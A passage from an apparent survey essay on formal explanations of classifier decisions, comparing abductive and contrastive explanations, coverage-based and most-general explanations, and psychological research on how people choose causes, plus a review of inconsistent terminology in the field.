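Condition 3 allows redundant features in an explanation. A triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, so an explanation that mentions both covers the same triangles as one that mentions only the sides. Cooper and Amgoud therefore also define a type of explanation from which no feature can be dropped, and a stricter type that keeps only one explanation from each group with the same coverage. The choice within each group is arbitrary, so the program might keep the explanation about the angles even if the classifier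 used only the sides.

Nothing links the five features in the loan example, so this method keeps all three AXps. Now suppose that everyone who goes bankrupt has to sell their home and rent. {U, S, R} would then cover everyone whom {U, S, B} covers, so the method would drop {U, S, B}. It would keep {U, D}, however many more applicants {U, S, R} covered, because some possible applicants with an unsecured loan and heavy debts own their homes. The method removes explanations whose cases another explanation already covers, but it doesn't choose among those that remain.

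It also takes a lot of computation, because the program has to solve a hard problem for each competitor, as with finding the shortest explanation for a random forest. Cooper and Amgoud reduce the work by checking only a sample, such as a data set. With *m* recorded instances and *n* features, the program then needs at most about *m*²*n*² steps, or 25 million for the bank's thousand applicants and five features. It doesn't need access to the inside of the classifier.

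Explanations computed from a sample hold only for that sample, and explanations of different decisions can contradict each other. Suppose a classifier labels a mouse a mammal and an eagle not a mammal. In a sample with no unusual animals, "it milks its young" explains the first label and "it lays eggs" explains the second. But a platypus does both, so together the explanations imply that it is a mammal and that it isn't. Cooper and Amgoud prove that explanations computed from the full space of possible instances cannot contradict each other this way.

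A sample can also make a good explanation look redundant. Suppose the five past applicants with {U, S, B} all happened to rent. In the bank's data, {U, S, R} would then cover all of them and 295 others, so the program would discard the bankruptcy explanation. But the bank's rule would still refuse a bankrupt homeowner with a short credit history who wanted an unsecured loan, even one without heavy debts.

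### From exact values to ranges

The features so far have had only two values. With a feature such as height, an ordinary AXp covers very few people, because it fixes the exact value. If a patient's height of 1.82 m and weight of 90 kg guarantee a prediction, we still don't know what the classifier would predict for someone 1.81 m tall.

*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) replaces each exact value in an AXp with a set of values that includes the instance's own. Any instance whose values all fall within these sets must get the same decision, and no set can grow without breaking this guarantee. For an ordered feature such as height, the set is a range.

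One of their examples is a classifier for student grades. The final score is the larger of two numbers, the mark for an optional research project and a weighted average:

0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework.

Scores from 7 up to but not including 9 get a B. A student gets a B with 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in the homework and 8 for the project. The quiz and project marks are enough to guarantee the B. The project mark alone brings the score to 8, and with 5 in the quiz, full marks in everything else would bring the weighted average only to 8.5. The inflated explanation is that the quiz mark was between 0 and 6.6 and the project mark between 7 and 8.8 (the exact upper limits are slightly higher). This is more useful to the student because it shows roughly how much higher the quiz or project mark would have had to be to make an A possible.

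The program widens one feature at a time, so the result can depend on the order. For example, a classifier might predict a high risk of disease if a patient's age in years plus weight in kilograms is at least 140. For a patient who is 65 and weighs 85 kg, widening the age first gives "at least 55 years old and at least 85 kg", while widening the weight first gives "at least 65 years old and at least 75 kg". In both explanations, widening either range further would include patients whose total is below 140.

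Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (2025), look for the largest inflated explanation of all. They measure the size of an explanation by the share of each feature's possible values that it allows, and multiply these shares together. If ages run from 20 to 80 and weights from 50 to 150 kg, the two explanations above have sizes of

25/60 × 65/100 ≈ 27% and 15/60 × 75/100 ≈ 19%,

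so the one that starts at age 55 is more general.

Their own example uses the same age and weight limits and adds blood type, which the classifier does not use. The classifier predicts high risk if a patient is at least 60 and weighs at least 80 kg. The patient in the example is 65, weighs 85 kg and has blood type A. The most general explanation is that the patient is between 60 and 80 years old and weighs between 80 and 150 kg. These ranges cover about 23% of the feature space.

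To find it, two programs take turns. One proposes the largest set of ranges that nothing has ruled out yet, and the other looks for a counterexample, meaning an instance within those ranges that gets a different decision. The search works on tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees. These trees compare each feature with a limited number of thresholds, so the programs can treat all values between two neighbouring thresholds alike. If the only thresholds are 60 years and 80 kg, the search might go like this:

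1. The proposer starts with every age and every weight. The checker finds a 40-year-old of 100 kg with a low risk. The patient's weight is on the same side of the threshold as this person's, so only the age can separate them, and the proposer has to exclude ages below 60.
2. The next proposal is ages 60 to 80 and every weight. The checker finds a 70-year-old of 60 kg with a low risk, so weights below 80 kg have to go too.
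3. The third proposal is ages 60 to 80 and weights from 80 to 150 kg. The checker finds no counterexample, and the search ends.

The proposer always offers the largest remaining candidate, so every larger one has already failed, and the result must be the largest valid explanation. In the worst case, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of features and also grows with the number of possible values.

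Izza and colleagues compared these explanations with ordinary inflated ones on 12 data sets of numerical features. The table gives averages for six of them, over 25 decisions each, with random forests as the classifiers and the faster of two solvers:

| Data set | Features | Coverage, ordinary inflated | Coverage, most general | Seconds to find the most general |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liver disorders | 6 | 0.4% | 4.2% | 13 |
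| Appendicitis | 7 | 5.3% | 18.4% | 97 |
| Banknotes | 4 | 11.8% | 24.1% | 21 |
| Wines | 13 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 196 |
| Irises | 4 | 9.7% | 9.9% | 0.6 |
| Cars | 6 | 52.4% | 53.6% | 0.1 |

Ordinary inflated explanations took less than a second to compute on average. The longer search for the most general explanation was worthwhile for the first four data sets but made almost no difference for irises and cars. Gains for individual decisions were sometimes far above average. In four of the 12 data sets, the most general explanation of at least one decision covered more than 3,000 times as much of the feature space as the ordinary one. The two kinds usually mentioned about the same number of features, but for wines the average fell from 11.2 in ordinary explanations to 4.3 in the most general ones.

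### Does the broadest explanation seem sensible?

Izza and colleagues argue that a person who gets only one explanation should get the most general, because that is "the one most likely to seem sensible". In their experiments, they measured coverage and running time but did not ask anyone to judge an explanation.

The measure of size gives some reason for doubt because it treats all ages, and all combinations of age and weight, as equally common. Izza and colleagues offer an alternative that uses the share of the training data within each range, but it still multiplies the shares for separate features. Suppose that half of all patients are over 60, half weigh over 80 kg, and these are the same people. Then half of all patients meet both conditions, but multiplying the shares gives a quarter. Cooper and Amgoud wanted explanations to take such dependencies into account.

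The largest explanation can also mislead the person it is for. In the example where age and weight are added together, the largest explanation was "at least 55 years old and at least 85 kg", and the patient weighed exactly 85 kg. This patient might well conclude that losing a kilogram could change the prediction, when they would have to lose more than ten. The smaller explanation, with its limit of 75 kg, shows this and would be the better choice for someone who can change their weight but not their age.

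Psychologists have found some preference for breadth. In 2012 the Edge Foundation asked academics, writers and artists for their favourite deep, elegant or beautiful explanation. Lombrozo notes that appeals to simplicity were everywhere in the nearly 200 replies, while some replies appealed to generality or breadth. In *Explaining Constrains Causal Learning in Childhood*, Walker, Lombrozo and colleagues showed 114 five-year-olds data that fitted two hypotheses, and asked them either to explain each observation or only to report it. Children who explained were more likely to favour the hypothesis that accounted for more of the observations. In another experiment in the paper, children who explained favoured the hypothesis that agreed with what they already knew.

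These findings don't quite support the claim about classifiers. The children were choosing between causal hypotheses, so a hypothesis that fitted more observations had more evidence behind it. The bank's three AXps are all certain, so wider coverage, like brevity, doesn't make any of them more likely to be true. The preference for prior knowledge also suggests that people may find a broad explanation odd if it conflicts with what they believe.

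### A few explanations for many images

Coverage is more obviously useful when the question is about a whole group of decisions. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) study such groups, which they call behaviours, in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. A behaviour might be all the photographs of ships that a network labels correctly, or all the photographs of trucks that it mislabels. They explain behaviours using concepts such as "harbour" or "forest", because single pixels mean little to people.

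To find the concepts, they use CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and locate each concept as a direction in a network's internal representation of an image. They can then erase a concept and see whether the label changes. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that preserves the label when all the others are erased, and that would no longer do so if any concept were dropped from it. To avoid testing every combination, they assume that restoring an erased concept never switches the network from its original label to another. They provide some evidence for this assumption, but the guarantee depends on it.

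A behaviour can have thousands of explanations. Canizales and colleagues first pick the one that covers the most images, then the one that covers the most of the remaining images, and so on. In the four behaviours they report in detail, five explanations covered every image with at least one of their methods for erasing concepts, and ten were usually enough with the others. For the bank's refusals, the same procedure would start with {U, S, R}, which covers 300 applicants. {U, D} would then add at most 119 more, and {U, S, B} at most four, so a manager who wanted to know why the bank turns people down could ignore bankruptcy.

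A few explanations covered many images each, while many others covered only a few. When the researchers split the images of a behaviour into two groups, the most frequent explanations were largely the same in both. Explanations with one or two concepts tended to cover more images than longer ones, partly because of the rule against superfluous concepts. If "harbour" is enough for an image, no larger set that includes "harbour" counts as an explanation for it.

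Some of the broadest explanations made little sense. For satellite images of crop fields that CLIP classified correctly, the five explanations with the highest coverage included "fairy" alone and "coal" alone. For ships, they included the combination of boat, sausage, wreck and sea. CLIP may rely on something irrelevant in these images, or the direction labelled "fairy" may represent a texture that has little to do with fairies. A developer would want to know about either problem, and high coverage is a good reason to investigate it first. But someone who only wanted to know why CLIP recognised their field would be unlikely to find "fairy" the most sensible answer, even if it covered many other fields.

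## Should an explanation cite the unusual condition or the probable one?

Someone who prefers general explanations looks for conditions that many cases share, but in everyday life people often cite whatever sets one case apart. As Hilton recounts, the legal theorists Hart and Honoré noticed this in the way people explain accidents. Suppose a train crashes, and it would have stayed on the track if it had been slower or lighter, or if one rail had not been bent. If trains normally run safely at that speed with that load, people will call the bent rail the cause and treat the speed and the load as background.

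Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, built their abnormal conditions focus model on this observation. According to the model, people compare an event with the normal case and cite a condition that the normal case lacks. The normal case serves as the foil when the person asking hasn't specified one. Miller illustrates the model with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded shortly after its launch in 1986. The explosion required both oxygen in the atmosphere and faulty seals in a booster rocket. People cite the seals because oxygen is present at every launch, but most shuttles don't have faulty seals.

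### What counts as normal

People judge what is unusual using knowledge that the description of a case may not contain. In one of Hilton and Slugoski's experiments, participants read that Sally bought something on a visit to a supermarket, that almost everyone buys something there, that she buys something in almost every other supermarket, and that she had almost always bought something in this one before. They concluded that nothing was special about Sally, the supermarket or the occasion. In another item, Ralph tripped over Linda while dancing. Almost everyone who dances with Linda trips over her, Ralph trips over almost every other partner, and he had almost always tripped over Linda before. Participants concluded that there was something special about both Ralph and Linda, even though the pattern of facts was the same as in Sally's case.

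The stated facts followed the same pattern, so they can't account for the difference. But the participants also knew that most people who visit a supermarket buy something, and that people only occasionally trip over their dancing partners. Compared with most people, then, Sally is ordinary, while Ralph and Linda are clumsy.

What is normal also depends on the comparison. Hilton points out that the seals are a poor explanation of why Challenger exploded on this launch and not on others. The cold weather is a better one, because it made the rubber in the seals lose its flexibility. The seals were still necessary for the disaster, and engineers who wanted to prevent another one would have reason to redesign them. In the loan example, a short credit history may be rare among the adults of a town, but at least 300 of the bank's 1,000 past applicants had one.

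Cheng and Novick (1991) propose a rival account of how people separate causes from enabling conditions. On their view, a cause varies together with the effect within a "focal set", the events that the context brings to mind. Oxygen is present at every launch, so it can't explain why some launches fail. The two accounts often agree, but covariation doesn't require rarity. If half of all rails were bent, and trains crashed on those rails and nowhere else, the bends would covary perfectly with the crashes without being unusual.

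Citing unusual conditions also doesn't suit every question. Hilton cites evidence that people explaining a normal state of affairs concentrate on normal conditions. Scientists often ask why things happen the way they usually do, and a bank manager who wants to understand typical refusals has little use for an explanation that fits only five of them.

### "If only..."

People don't simply pick the least probable condition, either, as Kahneman and Tversky (1981) showed in *The Simulation Heuristic* with a story about Mr Jones. Jones brakes hard for a yellow light, although he could easily have crossed. (In Miller's retelling, he drives through it.) When the light changes he sets off, and a truck rams his car at top speed.

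About 60 students read that Jones had left the office at his regular time but had taken an unusual route along the shore. A similar number read that he had taken his regular route but had left early. All of them then had to complete the sentence "If only..." as his family and friends might have done. The table counts their first answers by what they changed about the day:

| What the answer changed | Unusual route | Unusual time |
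| --- | --- | --- |
| The route | 33 | 8 |
| The time of departure | 2 | 16 |
| What Jones did at the light | 14 | 19 |
| The truck driver's presence | 13 | 18 |
| Something else | 3 | 1 |

Students were much more likely to change the route when the route was unusual, and to change the time when the time was unusual. None of them mentioned that Jones would have driven through safely if he had arrived two or three seconds earlier, even though the least probable condition was that the two vehicles reached the same spot at the same moment. Kahneman and Tversky conclude that people undo an event by restoring something normal rather than by swapping one arbitrary value for another that is just as likely. They compare exceptional events to peaks and normal ones to valleys, because it is easier to imagine an exceptional event becoming normal than the reverse.

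Attention also affects which condition people cite. In another version, the truck driver, Tom, had taken drugs, quarrelled at home and grabbed the car keys from the living room table. Of the students who answered on behalf of Tom's relatives, 68% imagined a change that kept him away from the scene, most often that the keys had not been left on the table. Only 28% of those who answered on behalf of Jones's relatives mentioned Tom at all.

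Hilton reports evidence that people tend to judge as causes the conditions they most easily imagine being different. But imagining an event undone is not quite the same as explaining it. In Kahneman and Tversky's story about a road accident, relatively few students undid the part about the drugged driver, although Kahneman and Tversky thought he was the natural cause.

Whether a person could control an event can also matter more than whether the event was unusual. Miller describes an experiment by Girotto and colleagues in which a Mr Bianchi comes home late and finds his wife unconscious, and she later dies. A stop at a bar had delayed him, as had three events outside his control, including abnormal traffic. When participants imagined how the outcome could have been different, they overwhelmingly removed the stop at the bar, whether or not stopping there was normal for him. By that standard,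 the loan applicant's choice of an unsecured loan might stand out, even though 899 others made the same choice.

### Probably true, or merely common

Calling an explanation "probable" may mean that it is likely to be true or that the condition it cites is common. In the Challenger case, oxygen is more probable than the seals in both senses. Everyone knew that oxygen was present and that the explosion depended on it, whereas the seals were only a likely cause. The seals are still the better explanation because, according to Hilton, the listener already knows about the oxygen and the speaker presupposes it. A good explanation must therefore be true, but being true isn't enough to make it good.

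Two of Hilton's experiments distinguish two ways an explanation can get worse. In one story, a factory worker sues his employer over his lung cancer because the factory's cancer rate is nine times that of comparable factories. Participants then learned that he smoked heavily and had a family history of lung cancer. They became less confident that the factory had caused his cancer and rated that explanation less true, less relevant and less good.

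In the other story, a hammer hits a watch and the watch breaks. The hammer seems to be the obvious explanation until one learns that the factory routinely tests its watches this way, which makes the blow normal and suggests that this watch had a flaw in its glass. The blow is still a cause, and participants were still just as sure that the watch broke because the hammer hit it, but they rated this explanation as less informative, less relevant and less good.

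Always choosing the most probable explanation would also favour vague ones. After the Challenger disaster, "something about the booster rocket" was more likely to be true than any specific fault in the rocket, but it was too vague to be useful. *The New York Times* spent much of its coverage narrowing the explanation, even though each more precise version was more likely to be false.

Miller also reports McClure's finding that people tend to judge explanations more by how useful and relevant they are than by how probable they are. McClure and Hilton studied actions that require both a goal and a precondition, such as going to a restaurant, which requires being hungry and having money. People judged the two together to be more probable than one alone, which is a mistake because two things can't both be true more often than one of them is. Yet they considered the goal alone the best explanation,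 except when the precondition was unlikely to hold, so having money is worth mentioning if the person is usually broke. The second experiment in *Attribution in conversational context* found that speakers explain the same event differently depending on what they believe the person asking knows about it.

Iser's warning against the most probable explanation is therefore reasonable if "probable" means that the cited condition is common, but not if it means that the explanation is likely to be true. The bank is certain that it refuses only unsecured loans, but a new applicant doesn't know this. A program that avoided the explanations most likely to be true would leave out the bank's rule, which new applicants need.

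Some AI research makes the opposite mistake. Leake criticises programs that choose the "best" explanation by likelihood or plausibility alone and ignore what the person asking needs to know. Researchers can also use the wrong probability. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, recommend explanations that are both likely and satisfying. They define "likeliness" as P(X | E), the probability of the event given the explanation, but they call it the posterior probability, which would be P(E | X), the probability of the explanation given the event. The two can differ greatly. For example, oxygen was certainly present given that there was an explosion, but an explosion is very unlikely given that oxygen is present, since almost every launch succeeds.

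A doctor who has to guess which disease a patient has needs P(E | X), and Lombrozo's experiments with alien diseases showed that people take it into account, though imperfectly. But P(E | X) can't help the bank choose among three AXps that are all certain.

### Statistics as explanations

Explanations can also cite probabilities. Miller borrows an example from Josephson and Josephson in which someone draws a ball from a bag that contains only red balls. "Because all the balls in the bag are red" doesn't explain why this ball is red. A better explanation is that somebody painted it. But the statistic does explain why we saw a red ball drawn, because the bag contained no other color.

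Miller adds the case of a student who asks why they got only 50% in an exam. Hearing that most people scored about 50% won't satisfy the student. Explaining why most people did badly would be better, and identifying the student's own mistakes would be better still. Iser likewise requires any explanation that relies on a statistical generalisation to include the causes of that generalisation.

Likewise, if the bank told the applicant that it had refused all 300 past applicants with unsecured loans, short credit histories and rented homes, the applicant would only wonder why it refuses such people. But if a journalist asked why the bank turns away so many applicants, the fact that 300 out of 1,000 had this combination would be a good part of the answer.

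### Norms about what people should do

The unusual conditions discussed so far have mostly been infrequent ones, but people also treat breaking a rule as abnormal. Knobe and Fraser tested this in *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008) with a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. The department's rules let administrative assistants take the pens but require professors to buy their own. In practice both groups take them. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Most participants said the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not.

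The professor and the assistant had both taken pens, and members of both groups did so all the time, so frequency doesn't distinguish them. Other researchers later told participants that the professors always took pens and the assistants never did. Knobe reports in *Person as scientist, person as moralist* that participants still showed the same pattern, although the assistant's behaviour was now the unusual one. In another experiment, opponents of abortion were more inclined than supporters of abortion rights to regard seeking an abortion as a cause of what happened afterwards.

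### When an unusual cause seems weaker

Both the pen story and the train crash involve conditions that are jointly necessary. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, predicted that the preference for abnormal causes would reverse when either cause is enough. They defined the strength of a cause *C* of an effect *E* as

strength = (1 − P(*C*)) × necessity + P(*C*) × sufficiency.

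Here P(*C*) is the probability of *C*. Necessity is the probability that *E* would not have occurred without *C*, with the other cause held as it actually was. Sufficiency is the probability that *E* occurs if *C* does, with the other cause free to vary. The score therefore depends mostly on necessity when *C* is unusual and on sufficiency when *C* is common.

They justify these weights with a guess about how people think. Someone who judges whether *C* caused *E* imagines various situations, and normal ones come to mind more often. The person checks whether *E* disappears in situations without *C*, and whether *E* still follows in situations with it. When *C* is rare, most imagined situations lack it, so most checks concern necessity.

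Suppose that one cause has a probability of 0.1, another has a probability of 0.9, and both occurred. If the effect requires both, each has a necessity of 1, and the sufficiency of each is the probability of the other. The rare cause then has a strength of

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99,

and the common cause has a strength of

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

If either cause is enough on its own, each has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0, because the other would have produced the effect anyway. The strength of each cause is then its own probability, 0.1 for the rare one and 0.9 for the common one.

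| | Rare cause (0.1) | Common cause (0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both necessary | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Either enough | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The formula also fits two earlier findings about how one cause affects judgements of another. In one game, Alex wins if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than a set number. He gets heads and rolls a 12. People were less inclined to say that he won because of the coin when he needed more than 11 from the dice than when he needed more than 2. When either the coin or the dice was enough to win, the difficulty of the roll did not affect how people judged the coin's role.

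To test the new prediction, Icard and colleagues recruited 480 people online for each of two experiments, and excluded those who misunderstood the stories. In one story, Suzy and Billy enter a room and set off a motion detector. The detector responded either to one person or only to two, and Billy either had permission to be there or did not. Participants rated their agreement that Billy caused the outcome on a scale from 1 to 7. The second experiment used improbable events in place of broken rules. The table gives the average ratings over four stories in each experiment:

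| | Abnormal cause | Normal cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules, both causes necessary | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Rules, either enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Frequencies, both causes necessary | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Frequencies, either enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The prediction held for both kinds of norm, but the experiments support its direction more than its exact values. When either cause alone was enough, abnormality lowered the ratings by less than one point, a modest change compared with the drop from 0.9 to 0.1 in the worked example. Icard and colleagues didn't test whether people imagine situations at random, and they treat P(*C*) as a mixture of frequency and propriety without explaining how to combine the two.

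### Do people mean "caused" or "is to blame"?

The reversal is hard to reconcile with a simpler explanation of the pen study, that people want to blame the professor and call him the cause to justify it. Billy breaks the same rule whether the detector responds to one person or two, yet breaking it makes him seem less of a cause when one is enough. Icard and colleagues accept that blame may explain some of the other effects. In their one story with a good outcome, for example, breaking a rule raised the ratings less than it did elsewhere, perhaps because people don't like to give wrongdoers credit.

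Schwenkler and Sievers, in *Cause, ‘Cause’, and Norm*, suspect that the effect of norms comes from the word "caused", which people often use to hold someone responsible. They rewrote the pen story so that it didn't say outright who had taken a pen. Agreement that Professor Smith "caused the problem" averaged 5.32 when the rules forbade him to take pens and 3.70 when they didn't. Agreement that he "took a pen" was nearly the same, at 5.82 and 5.97. "Took" is a causal verb too, so they infer that norms affect judgements of responsibility and not causal judgements in general. But they concede that the shortage depended on what two people did, while taking a pen depends only on the professor. Even the formula therefore gives little reason to expect norms to affect agreement with "took".

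Others object to normality more broadly. *Following the FAD* tests three theories of causation, two of which add typicality and normality to Halpern and Pearl's approach. All three failed to match people's judgments about several variations on a simple scenario, and the paper uses responsibility to repair the two that include normality. *Statistical norm effects in casual cognition* tests the 2017 formula against a rival hypothesis and controls for what the people in the stories know, which earlier experiments had often neglected. If knowledge or blame drives these effects, they may be weaker for a classifier, because the features of a loan application have no knowledge and can't be blamed.

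Supporters of the general approach have extended it to cases of double prevention. If Peter stops Jack from catching a bottle that Mike has knocked over, the spill depends on both Mike and Peter, but most people consider Mike the greater cause. *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* reports that these judgements also vary with how normal each person's action is.

### Counting the fewest data points

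Iser's formal version of anomaly selects the conditions that explain the fewest data points. For the refused loan, these are {U, S, B}, the AXp that covers only five past applicants. That result seems sensible, since a bankruptcy is the sort of thing a bank clerk might mention.

But the definition gives this result only if we restrict it to explanations from which no feature can be dropped. Adding features never increases coverage, so without this restriction the least common explanation is the complete description {U, D, S, R, B}, which covers one past applicant, the person asking. The criterion would then select every feature, although it is meant to shorten the list.

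Requiring minimality solves that problem but leaves a related one, because the count is still for the whole combination of conditions, not for each one. Six independent features that half of all applicants have will occur together in only one applicant out of 64. They would count as more anomalous than a single feature that one in 20 has, although each of the six is ordinary. The problem is worse with numerical conditions. An explanation that fixes an applicant's income at exactly £31,417 may cover nobody else, but that income is no more remarkable than £31,400. It is unusual only because it is so precise, like the exact second at which Mr Jones arrived at the crossing, which nobody thought of changing.

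The count also leaves out norms that aren't statistical. Suppose the bank requires proof of income and refuses anyone who doesn't submit it, and 600 of its 1,000 applicants didn't. Most people would say the missing document explains a refusal, for the same reason they cite the professor who takes pens against the rules. Iser's definition would rank that explanation last because so many applicants didn't submit the document.

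Even where it picks out something rare, the definition may pick a condition that made no difference. Bankruptcy was not necessary for this refusal, because the applicant's other properties were enough without it. This resembles the situations in which either cause is enough, where people regard an unusual cause as weaker. Icard and colleagues worked out their formula only for two causes, but one can extend it to the loan by letting the other features vary as they did among past applicants:

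| Property | Probability | Necessity | Sufficiency | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsecured loan (U) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.33 to 0.47 | 0.40 to 0.52 |
| Heavy debts (D) | 0.12 to 0.22 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.11 to 0.20 |
| Bankruptcy (B) | 0.01 | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.01 |

(The ranges arise because the bank's figures don't show how all the groups overlap. The calculation also assumes that the type of loan is independent of the applicant's other properties.)

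Bankruptcy ranks far below the other two. Another applicant has an unsecured loan, a short credit history and a bankruptcy, but has no heavy debts and owns a home. The bank would have lent to this person if any one of the three had been absent, so bankruptcy has a necessity of 1 and a strength of at least 0.99, more than either of the others. Here people would probably cite the rare condition. Iser's definition gives {U, S, B} a count of five in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

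A better definition would first identify the conditions the decision depended on, and then consider how rare they are. It would score single conditions instead of whole combinations, and use ranges instead of exact values for numbers. It would also need a comparison group, because a condition that is rare among the bank's applicants may be common among the people the applicant has in mind. Overdetermined decisions need a finer measure than a necessity of 0 or 1, and Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is one candidate. Norms are the hardest part to supply, because a data set shows how often applicants leave out their proof of income, but not that they should have included it. Somebody at the bank would have to add that rule by hand.

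## Which criteria are duplicates, and which names mislead?

Iser drew up the list of criteria partly because the literature contains "redundant and overlapping notions", some with misleading names. Iser doesn't identify these notions, but candidates are easy to find, and some are on Iser's own list.

### One explanation with four names

Shih, Choi and Darwiche introduced the AXp in 2018 as the "PI-explanation", or prime implicant explanation. A prime implicant is a set of conditions that guarantees an outcome, but no longer does if any one of them is dropped. The bank's rule has three prime implicants for a refusal, and our applicant meets all three. Darwiche and Hirth renamed the PI-explanation a "sufficient reason" in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), and they stress that it must consist of properties the instance really has. If an applicant's only bad marks are the unsecured loan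 and the heavy debts, the rule still has three prime implicants, but this refusal has only one sufficient reason.

Both names still appear together in *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023). The CXp also has synonyms. Darwiche and Ji (2022) call it a "necessary reason" in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*.

| Explanation | Name | Where it appears |
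| --- | --- | --- |
| AXp | abductive explanation | Ignatiev and colleagues |
| AXp | prime implicant explanation, PI-explanation | Shih, Choi and Darwiche |
| AXp | sufficient reason | Darwiche and Hirth; Audemard and colleagues |
| AXp | minimally sufficient reason | Iser |
| CXp | contrastive explanation | Ignatiev and colleagues |
| CXp | necessary reason | Darwiche and Ji |
| CXp | minimal required change | Iser |

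Synonyms like these slow a reader down but do little other harm. Using one name for different things is worse. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) applies "sufficient reason" to any set of features that guarantees the decision, even if some of them are superfluous. {U, D, R} is a sufficient reason for the refusal by that definition but not by Darwiche and Hirth's.

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026), the same researchers who compared explanations by coverage, use "sufficient reason" in almost the opposite sense. They mean new feature values that would be enough for a different decision. In the loan example, pledging property is a sufficient reason because it would have prevented the refusal. A reader who assumed the term meant the same thing in both papers would confuse what led to the refusal with what would have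 avoided it.

"Weak" and "strong" also mean different things in different papers. Iser uses them to distinguish subset-minimal from cardinality-minimal explanations. For Ignatiev and colleagues, a weak explanation doesn't have to be minimal, and a strong one is subset-minimal.

| Set | Iser's usage | Ignatiev and colleagues' usage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {U, D} | strong AXp | strong AXp |
| {U, S, R} | weak AXp | strong AXp |
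| {U, D, S} | not an AXp | weak AXp |

Amgoud and Cooper give "weak" and "strong" yet another meaning. A proposed change has "weak validity" if it alters the decision for this instance, and "strong validity" if every instance with the new values gets a different decision. It seems best to write "subset-minimal" and "cardinality-minimal" in full. Bassan and colleagues do roughly this, and they avoid the mathematical terms "local minimum" and "global minimum" because "local" and "global" already distinguish explanations of one decision from explanations of a whole model.

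### What is necessary about a necessary reason?

The set {D, S} is a necessary reason for our applicant's refusal in Darwiche and Ji's sense, yet neither feature is necessary. The applicant could have had no debts or a longer credit history, and the bank would still have refused after either change alone.

Darwiche and Ji defend the name by reading the set with an "or". The refusal did require heavy debts or a short credit history, since the bank lends to anyone who has neither. This reading is correct but easy to miss, because a sufficient reason takes an "and". The sufficient reason {U, D} means an unsecured loan and heavy debts, while {D, S} means heavy debts or a short credit history, yet both are written the same way.

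Even with the "or", the name is misleading when features have more than two values. In one of Darwiche and Ji's examples, a college rejects an applicant with a low test score, a medium grade average, a failed essay and a failed interview. The grade average and the essay together are a necessary reason. The college would have admitted the applicant if they had passed the essay and had high grades, but not if they had passed the essay and had low grades. Darwiche and Ji reply that the college would have rejected the applicant with low grades for a different reason, because what the real and hypothetical applicants have in common isn't enough for a rejection. The reason is therefore necessary for a rejection on the same grounds, but the applicant presumably cares more about being rejected at all.

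Amgoud and Cooper object that such a reason guarantees only that some change would work, and they consider it useless to a human reader if it doesn't specify which. Their own necessary reasons must alter the decision however one changes the features in them. Some decisions have no reason that meets this stricter requirement. One of their classifiers chooses an outing for a friend. It picks the beach on a hot day, and the mountain on a mild day if the friend likes climbing or on a freezing day if the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it picks the cinema. On a freezing day, a friend who likes reading goes to the cinema. Changing only the temperature alters that decision if the day becomes hot but not if it becomes mild. Changing only the activity alters it if the friend likes skiing but not if the friend likes climbing. Changing both features doesn't always work either, so the decision has no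 necessary reason in their sense, although temperature and activity are each a CXp.

Darwiche himself had used the name differently two years before the paper with Ji. For Darwiche and Hirth, a decision has a necessary reason only if it has a single AXp, and that AXp is the necessary reason. The definitions give four different answers for the refused loan:

| Definition of "necessary reason" | Necessary reasons for the refusal |
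| --- | --- |
| The only AXp (Darwiche and Hirth) | none |
| A CXp (Darwiche and Ji) | {U}, {D, S} and {D, B, R} |
| A set that alters this decision however one changes its features (Amgoud and Cooper) | the same three, and every larger set that contains one of them |
| A set that every refused applicant has in full (Amgoud and Cooper, for a whole class) | {U} |

Changing a plain "necessary feature", meaning one that belongs to every AXp, is certain to alter the decision only if all other features stay the same. Darwiche and Hirth give a classifier that outputs 1 when *z* is 1 and *x* and *y* are equal. If all three are 1, the only AXp contains all three, so each is necessary, and changing any one of them alone changes the output. But if *x* and *y* both change to 0, they are still equal and the output is still 1.

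### "Contrastive" and "counterfactual"

For Lipton, a contrastive explanation answers "Why P rather than Q?" A CXp identifies features that could change the decision to something other than P, without specifying which Q. This makes no difference when there are only two classes, such as granting or refusing a loan, because there is only one alternative. With three classes, it does. Suppose Amgoud and Cooper's classifier chooses the mountain for a climber on a mild day. The temperature and the activity are each a CXp. But if the climber asks "Why not the beach?", only the temperature is relevant, because the classifier chooses the beach only on hot days, whatever the activity.

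Darwiche and Ji distinguish "basic" contrastive explanations from "targeted" ones, which aim at a chosen class. Only the targeted kind has a foil, so one of the other names for the basic kind would be better. "Minimal required change" is probably the clearest, although it too doesn't specify what the new values should be.

"Counterfactual explanation" is often used as another synonym. According to Bassan and colleagues, contrastive and counterfactual explanations coincide if the distance between two instances is the number of features that differ. Darwiche and Ji claim, more narrowly, that the nearest instance with a different decision corresponds to one of the shortest CXps if all features have two values. For our applicant, that instance is an otherwise identical applicant who pledges property, which corresponds to {U}. {D, S} and {D, B, R} are also CXps, but they require more changes.

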